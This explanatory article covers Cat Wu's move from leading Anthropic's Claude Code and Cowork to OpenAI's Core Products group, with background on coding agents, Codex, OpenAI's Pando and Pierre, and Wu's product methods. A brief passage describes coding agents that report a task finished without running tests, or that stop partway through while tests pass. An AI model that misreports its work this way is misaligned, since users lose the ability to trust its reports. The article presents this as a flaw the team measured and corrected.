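# Cat Wu's Move from Anthropic to OpenAI and the Contest over Coding Agents

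## Cat Wu, Claude Code and Codex before November 2026

Catherine "Cat" Wu is a product manager who led product work on Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, from almost its beginning until the end of October 2026. She then joined OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and Codex, Claude Code's main rival. A coding agent carries out programming that a user requests in ordinary language. Both companies have also adapted this technology for office workers who do not program, and Wu ran Anthropic's version, Cowork, as well.

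### What a coding agent is

From 2021 to 2024, most AI tools for programmers were a form of autocomplete, suggesting a few lines of code as the programmer typed. Agents reached the market in early 2025, according to *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic*.

Suppose an online shop has a function that applies a discount to a price, and a test that checks it. For a $50.00 item at 10 percent off, the test expects $45.00, but the function returns $40.00. A developer types a request to fix the failing test. Software on the developer's computer sends the request to a model, the trained AI system that reads input and produces text, code or actions, along with a list of available tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model cannot open files or run commands on its own, so it first outputs a request to run the test. The software runs the test and sends back the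 error message. The model then requests the file that holds the function, which subtracts ten dollars instead of ten percent, and produces a corrected line. The software puts the line into the file, often after asking the developer for approval, and runs the test again. This time the test fails on a $19.99 item because the function returns 17.991 and the test expects 17.99. A second edit rounds the result to whole cents, the test passes, and the model writes a short summary of the changes.

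The software that passed messages back and forth in this example is the harness, which is everything around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. A coding agent is a model with a harness that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps towards a goal. The developer still directs the agent, verifies its output and makes the decisions that need judgment, according to a freeCodeCamp handbook on Claude Code.

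A company that trains its own models can train a behaviour into the model, build it into the harness, or leave users to assemble it from other tools. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, discussed this choice with Wu in a spring 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*. His example was the long session, which eventually holds more text than the model can process at once. His team tried rewriting the records of old tool use and cutting old messages, but settled on a simpler method, in which the harness has the model summarise the conversation so far and the session continues from the summary. For memory between sessions, the team used an equally simple solution, a text file that the harness loads automatically.

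Product management means deciding what a product should do, for whom and in what order, and judging whether it is good enough to release. In July 2026, Wu told the software developer Simon Willison that two years earlier a product manager typically talked to customers, spent six months getting other teams to agree on a requirements document, and wrote a thorough specification before anyone wrote code. Jess Yan, another Anthropic product manager, describes the job in *Product development in the agentic era* as a mix of craft and alignment, and recalls that alignment (meetings, status reports, ticket backlogs) filled most of the week.

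In a coding agent, many of these decisions concern how much the agent may do and which risks customers will accept. Early users of Claude Code asked for the agent to read web pages, which worried companies whose developers would run the tool on private code. Wu told Latent Space that the team had worked closely with Anthropic's lawyers on a restricted version that would open an address only if the user had supplied it or if it appeared in a page the agent had already fetched. Users also asked to let the agent edit files without stopping for approval each time. The team added that as an option because, Wu said, many users had come to trust the agent to edit, run the tests and report back later.

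### Wu's career up to 2024

According to 王 (2026), in *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI*, a Chinese news report on her move, Wu studied computer science at Princeton from 2013 to 2017, with an exchange period at ETH Zurich, and built a shared whiteboard application called Scratchwork with fellow students. After a year of technical work at YouTube, she was a product engineer from 2018 to 2020 at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI systems. There she expanded the community of people who label the data and worked with makers of self-driving vehicles, according to *Catherine Wu*, an investor directory's biography.

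In 2020 and 2021 she was an engineering manager at the company behind Dagster, an open-source tool for running data pipelines, where she led the creation of the company's first commercial product, Dagster Cloud. From October 2021 to August 2024 she was a partner at the venture capital firm Index Ventures, where she invested in business software, data infrastructure and developer tools. She kept programming in that job. AI Engineer's *Cat Wu*, a conference biography, mentions programs she wrote to scan the social network X for announcements of new companies and to find open-source projects that were gaining momentum.

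Wu did not hold the title of product manager in any of these jobs, but took it in August 2024 at Anthropic, on a team that connected research on new models with customers' needs.

### From a command-line experiment to Claude Code

Anthropic had been working on code for years by then. The company published an oral history, *The Making of Claude Code*, on 7 July 2026, and 字母榜's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), a retelling by a Chinese technology outlet, begins in 2021. Dawn Drain, a researcher who joined that year, spent most of her first three years trying to produce a model that could write code at least as well as she could. She and her colleagues started with single small functions, many of which failed their tests. In 2022 Anthropic built its first product, a coding assistant inside the editor VS Code that offered a few suggestions for each question. It could not search a project or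 run anything. The researchers then connected a model to a command line that stayed open inside a container, an isolated environment on a computer, so that the model could run its code and receive the output. They built this loop, the same one as in the discount example, for training and research before anyone sold it.

Cherny joined in September 2024, in an experimental group called Anthropic Labs. In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, he calls the product's start accidental. Nobody had asked him for a command-line tool, though the company had a vague sense that it was time for some kind of coding product. He was learning to use Anthropic's public programming interface, and one of his experiments put the Claude model in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. At first it did odd jobs, such as commenting on the music he was playing,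 which it did through AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs on a Mac. *How Claude Code is built* (2025) traces his idea of giving the model much wider use of the terminal to a conversation with Wu, who was then studying how AI agents use computers. Once the model could work on code there, he began using it every day.

Anthropic employees showed little interest at first. Cherny's demonstration video got two or three likes on the company's Slack, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, which also draws on the oral history. Wu was among the most active early users. She used the tool, then called Claude CLI, to build small applications for analysing user feedback and to run evaluations to learn which benchmarks the company should trust. She also used it to build reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains by trial and reward.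 She spent dozens of hours instructing the tool to build these environments and wrote none of the code by hand.

She also sent Cherny long messages of feedback. He replied quickly, often to say he had already added the feature or fixed the bug. Eventually he asked whether she wanted to join. He told Latent Space that the team was considering several candidates for product manager at the time, and that he had told his manager he wanted Wu.

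The original team was Cherny and two colleagues, and Wu joined as use of the tool spread. The more detailed accounts agree that the prototype was Cherny's, although Anthropic's *Claude Code Live* (2025), the page for a webinar that March, presents Wu and Cherny together as the creators. Wu took part in the early conversation, was a demanding user for months, and then managed the product.

Anthropic's engineers and researchers got access that autumn, and Cherny remembers the chart of daily users as vertical for days. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked him, "Hey, are you forcing engineers to use this?" Staff debated whether to release the tool at all. People outside the company were unenthusiastic when they tried it. TMTPost reports Wu's recollection that some found it interesting but complained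 about the number of bugs. The gap may be partly because Anthropic's staff used the tool for free and could take problems straight to the person who wrote it.

The team released the tool on schedule in February 2025 as a research preview, under the new name Claude Code. Early versions made mistakes and got stuck in loops that cost users money. Cherny defended the product by saying that Anthropic had designed it for the models it expected to have later. He told Latent Space that a company wanting broad appeal at once would build something like Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, but his team wanted to build something at a much earlier stage that might become a big product in a year or so. This is also why Claude Code had so little interface. In the same interview, Wu described her own role as "a pretty light touch". Most features came from engineers building what they themselves wanted,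 while she cleared obstacles and the whole team guessed at what models would do well in three months.

Anthropic then made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, with connections to code editors and to GitHub, where many teams store and review their code. Over the rest of that year, the company extended the agent to longer tasks and gave users better ways to undo its changes.

### Cowork

Claude Code can read files and run commands, so it is useful for more than programming, and people outside engineering began using it. Cherny said half of Anthropic's sales team used it every week. Fortune (2026) reported that customers with no programming background used it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. They had to use it in a terminal, which most office workers never open.

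Anthropic responded by launching Cowork in January 2026. Fortune describes it as a file management agent and essentially a user-friendly version of Claude Code. The team built it in about a week and a half, largely using Claude Code. They could work this quickly because most of the parts already existed, and the new work was mainly presenting them to a different kind of user.

Wu also took on the new product, Cowork, and by April 2026 Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else* introduced her as head of product for both Claude Code and Cowork. In March she had described a workflow that used chat for thinking, Claude Code for code and Cowork for other tasks. According to AI Engineer, users disliked having to choose a product for each task and then carry context from one to another, and in September 2026 Anthropic merged Cowork with its ordinary chat.

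### Two weeks at Cursor's maker

Wu had left Anthropic once before. On 1 July 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that Claude Code's two leaders, Wu and Cherny, had gone to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. Cherny was to be chief architect and head of engineering, and Wu head of product. *Anysphere hires Anthropic’s Claude Code leaders amid AI talent race* (2025), a summary of that report, points out that Cursor relied on Anthropic. Anysphere was therefore both a customer of Anthropic and a competitor of Claude Code.

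Wu and Cherny were back at Anthropic about two weeks later. Mascarenhas (2025) called the reversal surprising in *Sources*, a report for The Information that circulated on 16 July. Accounts of the episode give the positions and dates but no reason from Wu for leaving or returning, so reading it as a sign of discontent or loyalty is guesswork. She and Cherny moved together both times in the summer of 2025, but Cherny stayed at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

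### Codex

OpenAI has used the name Codex for two things. The first, in 2021, was a model trained on computer code, which GitHub used for its autocomplete tool Copilot. The second, which competes with Claude Code, is an agent. OpenAI released a command-line version in April 2025, two months after Claude Code's preview, and in May it added a version inside ChatGPT that works on a copy of the user's code on OpenAI's servers. Introducing its interview with Wu and Cherny that spring, Latent Space grouped the two products as the command-line agents from the main laboratories. The same introduction listed the code editor Windsurf as a three-billion-dollar purchase by OpenAI, but that deal collapsed in July.

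By the autumn OpenAI had a model made for coding, GPT-5 Codex, to go with its harness, Codex CLI. In October Willison (2025) recommended the programmer Peter Steinberger's long description of how he worked with the two, and praised it as dense with practical tips. By then an experienced developer could organise his whole way of working around Codex, though one enthusiast's account is little evidence about the wider market.

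During 2026 OpenAI took Codex in the direction that Anthropic had taken with Cowork. By June its users included analysts, marketers and designers. ChatGPT also gained an agent for general office tasks, ChatGPT Work. TMTPost reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in May that ChatGPT and Codex should become a single product experience. At the end of October, as Wu was leaving Anthropic, OpenAI announced that from December subscribers would have a shared allowance for the advanced features of ChatGPT and Codex. It also emailed some customers to say it would soon start a small test combining ordinary chat with ChatGPT Work, much as Anthropic had combined chat with Cowork the month before.

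## The appointment and OpenAI's Core Products group

Wu's last working day at Anthropic was Friday, 30 October 2026. On Tuesday, 3 November, she announced on X that she had left. The next day she announced that she was joining OpenAI to lead product management for Core Products, the group that builds ChatGPT, Codex and the API through which outside developers use OpenAI's models.

These are American dates. Asian outlets mostly dated the two posts 4 and 5 November, because it was already the next day there. 王 had published the news of the OpenAI job by 10:21 a.m. on 5 November in Beijing, which was 6:21 p.m. on 4 November in San Francisco.

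Sources disagree about when Wu left Anthropic, and time zones alone don't explain the difference. In a profile of Wu, 王 wrote that the coming Friday would be her last day, which would mean she announced a job at Anthropic's main rival while still working for Anthropic. 王 almost certainly misread her post. TMTPost gives her last day as 30 October. 信報財經新聞's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*, a Hong Kong newspaper report, and mako's *ניהלה את הכלי הכי חשוב בתעשייה ועורקת למתחרה* (2026), an Israeli one, both say she left the week before the announcement.

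The date Wu started at OpenAI is less clear. In the Chinese technology report *OpenAI挖走Claude Code核心操盘手！前产品负责人Cat Wu正式加盟* (2026), 快科技 wrote that Wu had announced she had formally joined, whereas TMTPost wrote on the same day that she was going to join.

### Wu's two posts

Wu wrote in English, but the fullest accounts of both posts are Chinese translations, so their substance is more certain than their wording.

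Wu's farewell post mostly looked back at Claude Code. She retold the story of building a training environment with the early tool, which she said had led her to join the team. In her account, users at first had to approve most of the agent's actions by hand and used it mainly to answer questions and write tests. By the time she left, she wrote, Claude could develop new products and carry out large code migrations, such as moving a whole codebase to a different language or framework.

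Someone asked in the replies whether Wu would take six months off. She answered "post agi!", meaning after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). 王 called this a hint of what was coming. It suggested that she did not plan a long rest, but it did not indicate where she was going.

In her second post, as paraphrased by 快科技, Wu said she greatly admired OpenAI, her new employer. She credited the company with showing the world that scaling works, meaning that AI systems keep improving as developers train them with more computing power and data. She also praised it for bringing AI to more than a billion people, which matches the weekly user count OpenAI reported in August. Finally, she said OpenAI had always believed good products were central to its mission.

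She then said she wanted to build agents that support individuals and teams while leaving users in control. According to 王, she added that this should give people more time for the work and the lives they love. 信報財經新聞 instead translates the description roughly as agents that escort and protect, and does not mention control. Perhaps Wu used an English idiom for backing someone up, which one translator took as support and another as protection. Several outlets mention control, however, so it is unlikely that a translator added it.

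In the first of the two posts, Wu counted it as progress that users no longer had to approve most actions. In the second, she promised that users would stay in control, by which she cannot have meant that they would approve every step. The translations contain no further definition of control.

None of this is strong evidence of why she moved, because people who change jobs usually praise their new employer in public, and Wu had praised Anthropic just as warmly the day before. The post is more useful as a statement of what she hoped to work on. She wrote about agents in general and, in the available translations, did not name a product she would run.

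Brockman and Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Core Products, both reposted the announcement and welcomed Wu. Sottiaux then punned on her name in the replies with "CatGPT". Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, also congratulated her, as did Peter Steinberger, the programmer whose account of working with Codex had circulated a year earlier.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed the appointment to Business Insider. According to 王's account of the story, a spokesperson said Wu would report to Sottiaux and work with Nick Turley on enterprise products and Ashley Alexander on consumer products.

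Wu is one level below the head of the group, alongside two colleagues who look after different kinds of customer. OpenAI did not say whether either has authority over her decisions, or she over theirs. At Anthropic she was responsible for two products. Her new title covers product management across a group with more products and far more users.

### The reorganisation of May 2026

Core Products was about six months old when Wu joined. In May 2026, according to TMTPost, OpenAI brought ChatGPT, Codex and the API into a single core product team. Sottiaux, widely known as Tibo and previously head of Codex, took charge of core products and the platform. Brockman took responsibility for overall product strategy. Turley, who had led ChatGPT, moved to the enterprise business, and Alexander took consumer products.

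Brockman wanted a single product experience, and he also argued that OpenAI should compete for consumers and businesses at the same time. He gave the combined group to the head of the coding agent rather than the head of ChatGPT, which had many more users. This suggests that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become more like Codex, which carries out work as well as answering questions. Turley's new post was also significant, since Brockman said in early November that business customers were bringing in more than half of the company's revenue.

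*OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune in June, reported that OpenAI wanted to turn ChatGPT into a "super app", a single interface for its main products. Sottiaux was central to the effort. The company was also heading towards a stock market listing and hoped to persuade both users and potential investors that it offered much more than chat.

Sottiaux gave more detail in an interview a few hours after OpenAI's DevDay developer conference on 29 September. *重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代”，市场还未理解这三大趋势*, by 董, reports that Sottiaux was by then also leading Dots, a new platform for personal agents. A dot is an agent that stays active around the clock and follows its user across devices. Each user had one dot in the public test, but Sottiaux said people would soon be able to create several with different jobs. He already had one that only watched Twitter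 for him.

Sottiaux expected these products to merge. ChatGPT's chat and Work modes would become one, and everything Dots could do would eventually be available inside ChatGPT. He also wanted to remove many of the settings users face. He complained that choosing a model and how hard it should think practically required a doctorate in the subject, and he hoped to get rid of such choices as soon as possible.

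The platform half of his job concerns other companies' software. Sixteen partners had adopted a feature that lets people sign in to their services with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI also planned to share revenue with the makers of popular plug-ins, which connect ChatGPT to outside services. It would judge plug-ins by their quality and by how many people kept using them, and would stop recommending bad ones.

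Plans like these leave a head of product management with a lot to decide. The merger of chat and Work is one example. If a user asks for help planning a trip to Lisbon, a chatbot would write an itinerary in a few seconds, while an office agent might spend twenty minutes comparing flights, put the results in a spreadsheet, and ask to open the user's calendar. With two modes, the user chooses between these before typing. With a single text box, OpenAI has to decide how the system will choose, when it should ask first, and how much of the user's allowance a wrong guess may use up. Someone planning a holiday may mostly care about speed, while a company may want to block access to calendars for all its staff. Alexander and Turley could reasonably want different defaults, and Wu's job, as OpenAI described it, involves working with both of them.

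OpenAI has not said that Wu will manage this merger. The work would be familiar to her after Anthropic's merger of chat and Cowork, though, and TMTPost points out that OpenAI's recent changes overlap considerably with her earlier job.

### What nobody had disclosed

Sottiaux runs the Core Products group, which includes ChatGPT, Codex and the API. OpenAI had not said which products Wu would be responsible for, according to TMTPost. Some reports describe her as directly running all three, perhaps because her title includes the words Core Products, but engineers often report to someone other than the head of product management.

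Translation may have made the confusion worse. 信報財經新聞 describes the job as the management of core products rather than product management, which makes it sound much bigger. Wu may be responsible for every product in the group, or she may concentrate on agents, the only kind of product she mentioned in her post, while other managers keep the rest.

The headlines also went further than the evidence on how the move came about. 快科技 used a Chinese verb for poaching, which implies that OpenAI went after Wu. mako chose a Hebrew word for defecting, which implies that the initiative was hers. TMTPost reports that there was no public information on whether OpenAI made the first approach or how long the two sides had talked. Hiring for a job this senior usually takes more than a few days, so they had probably been in contact before her last day at Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor Wu had disclosed her pay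 or any grant of shares.

Her reasons for leaving are just as unclear. Anthropic had updated the prospectus for its stock market listing on 2 November, the day before Wu announced her departure, and expected to sell shares to the public later that month. When people suggested that she had timed her exit around the share sale, Wu replied that this had played no part in her decision, 王 reports. Her reply gave no other reason. The same account includes OpenAI's confirmation of the hire but no comment from Anthropic.

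Two other members of the Claude Code team had left in the last week or so of October. Neither they nor Wu criticised Anthropic or gave a specific reason for leaving in their farewells. One of the two, the engineer Thariq Shihipar, said on 24 October that he would rest before starting something new, and named Wu among the Claude Code colleagues worth following. On 26 November he announced that he had also joined OpenAI, according to 云头条's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026). He and Wu had given a joint interview in July, but there is no public evidence that they planned their moves together.

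## The view that OpenAI hired product skill it lacked

One explanation for the hire is that OpenAI had excellent models but was worse than Anthropic at turning them into agents people liked using. If the leading models are close in ability, a customer choosing between Codex and Claude Code will mostly notice other things, such as how often the agent interrupts, whether it finishes what it started, and how hard its work is to check. Coding agents are still new, so very few people have made decisions about these things for a successful one, and Wu had done so for most of two years.

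In early November, Sottiaux described agents as powerful but frustrating to use. AI Engineer gives an example from Claude Code, in which the agent writes code that passes its tests but stops partway through the assignment. Tests of the code can't catch this, so Wu's team also evaluated the agent's behaviour.

Thariq Shihipar, the Claude Code engineer who joined OpenAI three weeks after Wu, described a different frustration in an interview covered by 爱范儿's *Claude Code灵魂人物，开始反思Vibe Coding的未来了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. He pays for two AI subscriptions at $200 a month each, has never used up his allowance, and rarely feels limited by the models' intelligence. But when he built a game with an agent, the model made many design decisions that he discovered only when he played it and the characters did things he had never heard of. He then set up a folder called "human", where all code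 must have full comments, readable names and short lines, so that he could adjust the design himself. Shihipar is an expert working on a hobby project, and people with harder problems may well want a more intelligent model first.

OpenAI had admitted earlier in 2026 that it was behind among business customers and developers. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI had to "nail productivity", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. Malik (2026), a technology writer and investor, argued in February that Codex had lost developers' attention. He pointed out that Claude Code's annual revenue had risen from $1 billion to $2.5 billion in six weeks.

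But Simo complained mainly about distraction. OpenAI had been working on a video generator, a web browser, hardware and shopping features at once, and people who had worked there said computing power moved unpredictably between teams. Even good product managers would struggle in those conditions. The reorganisation in May addressed the lack of focus, so if that was the main problem, Wu joined a group that was already recovering.

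### The Steinberger hire

An earlier hire fits the skills explanation better. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer whose account of working with Codex had circulated in 2025, announced on 15 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. By then he was famous for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs continuously on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can manage email and operate a web browser. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* that Steinberger built the first prototype in an hour because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed. By early February, more than 145,000 people had starred the project on GitHub.

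OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents", according to CRN's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026). Altman expected this work to quickly become central to OpenAI's products. Malik approved of the hire because Steinberger wrote more code than almost anyone and used OpenAI's tools, so he would run into their faults every day. By September OpenAI was testing Dots, which also stays active around the clock, but it is unclear how much of it is Steinberger's work.

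So OpenAI had someone with good intuition about agents months before it hired Wu, but he had not recently run a product with a large team. He had spent 13 years building a software company and told an interviewer that the "people stuff" had worn him out. Wu's experience is in getting a group of engineers to release things quickly.

### Pando and Pierre

OpenAI made two other announcements in the week it hired Wu, both about a problem that appears when many agents write code at once.

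Most programmers keep their code in Git, a system that records every version of a project. They make changes on a branch, a separate line of work, then push, or upload, the changes to a server, where other people and programs fetch them. Eventually someone merges the branch into the main version. An engineer working alone might have one branch waiting for automated checks, while an engineer with ten agents might have ten. Each push starts several checks, all of which have to fetch the code.

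OpenAI's servers began to fail under this load in late 2025. *OpenAI Pando* (박, 2026), a Korean walk-through of the company's engineering post, reports that fetches and pushes slowed down, merges failed, and reliability at one point fell below 90 percent. Part of the trouble was how servers commonly keep copies of a Git repository consistent. If a system puts every change in a single order, an agent fixing the login page has to wait for an agent editing the documentation, even though the tasks are unrelated.

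Pando, which OpenAI described publicly on 2 November, replaces the Git server but lets developers keep using their usual Git commands. It stores each push as a sealed bundle of data and separately records where the branch now points. Two pushes interfere with each other only when they target the same branch. The disadvantage, Nesbitt (2026) explains in *This Week in Source Control*, is that someone reading several branches may see them as they were at slightly different moments. Pando also saves work on downloads by sending bundles it already has, whereas a Git server normally assembles a new one for each fetch. Its regional caches hold the right bundle more than 99 percent of the time.

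InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) attributes a drop of nearly 80 percent in the median push delay to these two changes. That drop is measured against a system that was already struggling, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest pushes took. Still, Pando now handles all development in OpenAI's main repository and sends out nearly a petabyte of data a day. One engineer designed it, a team of agents wrote the code, and it went from design to live use in ten weeks. This suggests that OpenAI could still build software well, but Pando is an internal system that Codex customers don't use.

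They do use software from Pierre, the small company OpenAI agreed to buy on 4 November. Suppose Codex fixes a bug by changing five files. The developer opens the list of files with Pierre's Trees and compares the old and new lines with its Diffs, both of which were already part of the Codex app. If the agent has chosen a bad variable name, the developer can correct it in Diffs' edit mode. 新智元's *OpenAI收购神秘团队！奥特曼要在Codex里再造一个GitHub* (2026), a Chinese report on the purchase, contrasts this with going back to a code editor, changing the name there and pushing again. It argues that people can't keep up with reading the tens of thousands of changed lines that dozens of agents produce.

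Pierre's other product, Code Storage, lets an application create and manage Git repositories for its users. One customer, Lovable, builds websites from a few typed sentences. In August it was creating more than eight million repositories a week, according to 听雨 (2026), in *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞*. That averages about 13 a second, with a peak of 250. The deal still requires regulatory approval. Once it closes, OpenAI plans to add these storage features to Codex. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) quotes OpenAI's hope "to set the standard for modern software development".

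Trees and Diffs are open source and OpenAI was already using them, so it mostly gains Code Storage and the people who made all three. This is decent evidence that OpenAI was willing to pay for careful product work. Sottiaux was enthusiastic, comparing Pierre to a computer's working memory and talking of reinventing everything.

Commentators infer from these events that OpenAI has a plan to take over a programmer's whole working day, to be carried out by the recruits from Anthropic. OpenAI itself connected Pando with Pierre, but not with Wu. The Information had reported in March that OpenAI was building a replacement for GitHub, and Pando had been in live use since April, so only the announcements came in the same week.

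Other companies were doing much the same. Cursor began testing its own code hosting in August. Anthropic said in October that it had replaced Git internally with a system called Scion to handle 30,000 merges a day. On 5 November, *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) described a redesign that lets thousands of agents push to one repository. Code storage was a problem for the whole industry, so OpenAI's work on it doesn't show that the company was behind Anthropic.

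### Who else left Anthropic

Wu was one of several people who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI that autumn.

| Person | Work at Anthropic | Status of the move to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cat Wu | Head of product for Claude Code and Cowork | Announced 4 November and confirmed by OpenAI |
| Austin Lau | First growth marketer, promoting Claude Code to developers | Announced the same day as Wu; joined the Codex growth team |
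| Anthony Morris | Started Claude Code's desktop version | Left Anthropic on 24 October; a leaker reported the move on 18 November, but Morris had not announced it by 27 November |
| Thariq Shihipar | Engineer who designed agents' tools and the ways they interact with users | Left Anthropic on 24 October; announced 26 November |

The later dates come from Chinese reports and may be a day ahead of American ones. Jenny Wen, who had led design for Claude, also left Anthropic, but she went to Elon Musk's xAI.

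Reports give different totals because they count different things. In early November, 信報財經新聞 counted three departures from Anthropic (Wu, Shihipar and Morris), but only Wu had by then announced a job at OpenAI. On 26 November, 云头条 counted the two Claude Code members who had announced a move to OpenAI and left out Lau, who worked in marketing. 爱范儿 reached four the next day by adding Lau and treating the leak about Morris as true. On the evidence in late November, three people had confirmed moves to OpenAI and a fourth had probably made one.

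爱范儿 overstated the case when it concluded that OpenAI had acquired a ready-made Claude Code team. The group consists of a product manager, an engineer, a marketer and perhaps a second engineer, and it doesn't include Cherny, who created the product.

### How Wu worked at Anthropic

Wu has explained her methods at length in essays and interviews. In April 2026 she told Lenny's Newsletter that the time needed for many features had fallen from six months to one month, and sometimes to a day. She said Anthropic's newest model had helped a little, but gave most of the credit to how the team worked.

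The team started with a narrow goal. A model can do so many things that the biggest problem becomes vagueness about whom a feature is for and why. Her example was professional developers who were tired of permission prompts, the agent's requests for approval before it acts. The goal was to eliminate those prompts safely. An engineer given that goal knows what to build and what would count as failure.

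Engineers then built a working version and gave it to colleagues. If they kept using it, the team improved it and released it more widely, almost always as a research preview. Anthropic used that label to warn customers that it might not support the feature forever, which made releasing it less of a commitment. A standing "launch room" included the people responsible for documentation, marketing and developer relations, who could have an announcement ready the next day. Wu still wrote formal requirements for ambiguous features and those that needed a lot of infrastructure.

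This system needs engineers who can judge what users want, and Wu preferred to hire them rather than more product managers. The best could read a complaint on X and release a fix by the end of the week with almost no help from her. AI Engineer lists the desktop version of Claude Code and AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets the agent ask the user to clarify a task, among the features that began as the team's own experiments. 爱范儿 credits the desktop version to Morris and AskUserQuestion to Shihipar. Two of the best examples of Wu's method are therefore other people's work. That is how the method is supposed to work, but it makes her own contribution hard to measure. If the leak about Morris is right, OpenAI now has all three.

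Some of her advice is specific to AI. She wanted prototypes to use as much computing as they needed, because an early limit on cost can make a workable feature look impossible. She also recommended asking a model to reflect on its own mistakes. If an agent keeps reporting that it has finished without running the tests, a product manager can ask it why. The answer might cite an instruction to keep responses short. That explanation may be wrong, but it is easy to change the instruction and run the task again.

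Wu also built individual features before models were good enough to make them work, as the team had done with Claude Code itself. The team removed aids that better models no longer needed. Early versions of Claude Code had to remind the model regularly to update its to-do list, and the team deleted the reminders when a later model updated the list reliably.

### The table test

A team building for the next model has to guess what that model will be able to do. Wu's best-known way of tracking models' abilities was to ask each new one to add a tool for drawing tables to Excalidraw, an open-source whiteboard that runs in a browser. She began in October 2024 with a Claude model.

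It is a good test because the request is only one sentence long but takes several steps to carry out. The agent has to work out how the existing drawing tools fit together, add a new one, let people type in the cells, and make sure the table still works after being moved, resized and saved. A weak attempt might produce a grid that looks right but breaks when someone resizes it.

For months every new model failed at the task, though each got further than the last. Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded occasionally. By Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the team was comfortable attempting it live in front of professional developers.

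The middle stage is the most interesting for a product manager. If a model succeeds one time in five, three independent attempts give it about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). A programmer can run all three, test the results and throw away the bad ones, so a research preview for programmers already makes sense. An accountant who asks for a spreadsheet may be unable to tell which of the three is right, and would be better off waiting for the next model. A team that starts building at this stage also has the interface ready when the success rate rises.

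One task is a small sample, and "comfortable doing it on stage" is a loose standard. The test is also weak evidence of how a model would handle a company's private code, which may be much larger and messier than Excalidraw's. But because the request stayed the same for well over a year, Wu could see how fast the models were improving at something she understood.

### What she could bring to OpenAI

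OpenAI could have learned all of this without hiring Wu. Anyone can listen to the interviews, label a feature a research preview or give GPT-6 the Excalidraw task. Claude Code's source code had also leaked, after a mistake that Wu said two layers of human review had missed.

Her judgement is harder to copy. She had to decide which experiments deserved more work, which faults early users would tolerate, and how far ahead of the current model to build. "It is very hard to be the right amount of AGI-pilled," she told Lenny's Newsletter, meaning that a team can easily believe too much or too little in future models. She developed this judgement through dozens of releases and takes it with her to OpenAI. But she shared these decisions with Cherny, who set the direction for the next three to six months while she worked out how to get there. She said they agreed about 80 percent of the time and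 otherwise deferred to whoever cared more. She will need to build a similar partnership there with someone else, most likely Sottiaux.

Wu can't legitimately bring Anthropic's confidential information to OpenAI, such as its plans, its customers' data and the results of its unreleased models. Trade-secret law and employment contracts generally forbid using this information at a new employer. Much of it would also go out of date quickly in a business where a feature takes a month to build.

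The loss still matters for her own work, because knowing what the next model can do makes it much easier to build for. Wu spent two years at Anthropic learning where Claude models failed. OpenAI's models may fail in other places, and a reminder Claude no longer needs might still help GPT-6.

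## The view that the prize is a billion users

Wu wrote that she admired OpenAI for showing that scaling works and for bringing AI to more than a billion people. She didn't mention any gap in its product skill that she might fill. If she meant what she wrote, the attraction was mostly the size of the audience. OpenAI wants people who use ChatGPT for answers to start using it for work, and someone who decides how that happens will affect far more people than someone in a similar role at Anthropic.

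### Two meanings of scaling

In AI research, scaling refers to training, and OpenAI researchers made the best-known case for it in 2020. In January of that year, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted the next piece of a text. Their measure was loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the size of the model, the amount of data or the computing power, as long as the other two didn't become a bottleneck. For computing power, the relation was roughly

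L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the computing used in training, with the size of the model chosen to make the best use of it. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Suppose a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of 10 percent. Its loss is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. With ten times the computing the loss falls to about 2.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 13 percent.

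That is a small gain for ten times the computing. But the trend held over a very wide range, so before paying to train a much larger model, a company could estimate how well it would predict text. In May 2020 OpenAI published the paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. A user could type a few English words with their French translations, then another English word, and GPT-3 would often translate it without further training.

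Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers, and all four co-founded Anthropic in 2021. As praise for research, Wu's remark therefore applies almost as well to the company she had just left.

It fits OpenAI better if she was also thinking of products. 信報財經新聞 translates her remarks about scaling and the billion people as a single sentence. 快科技 reports that she credited OpenAI with showing that AI at scale is feasible, and "at scale" could easily describe a service with a huge number of users.

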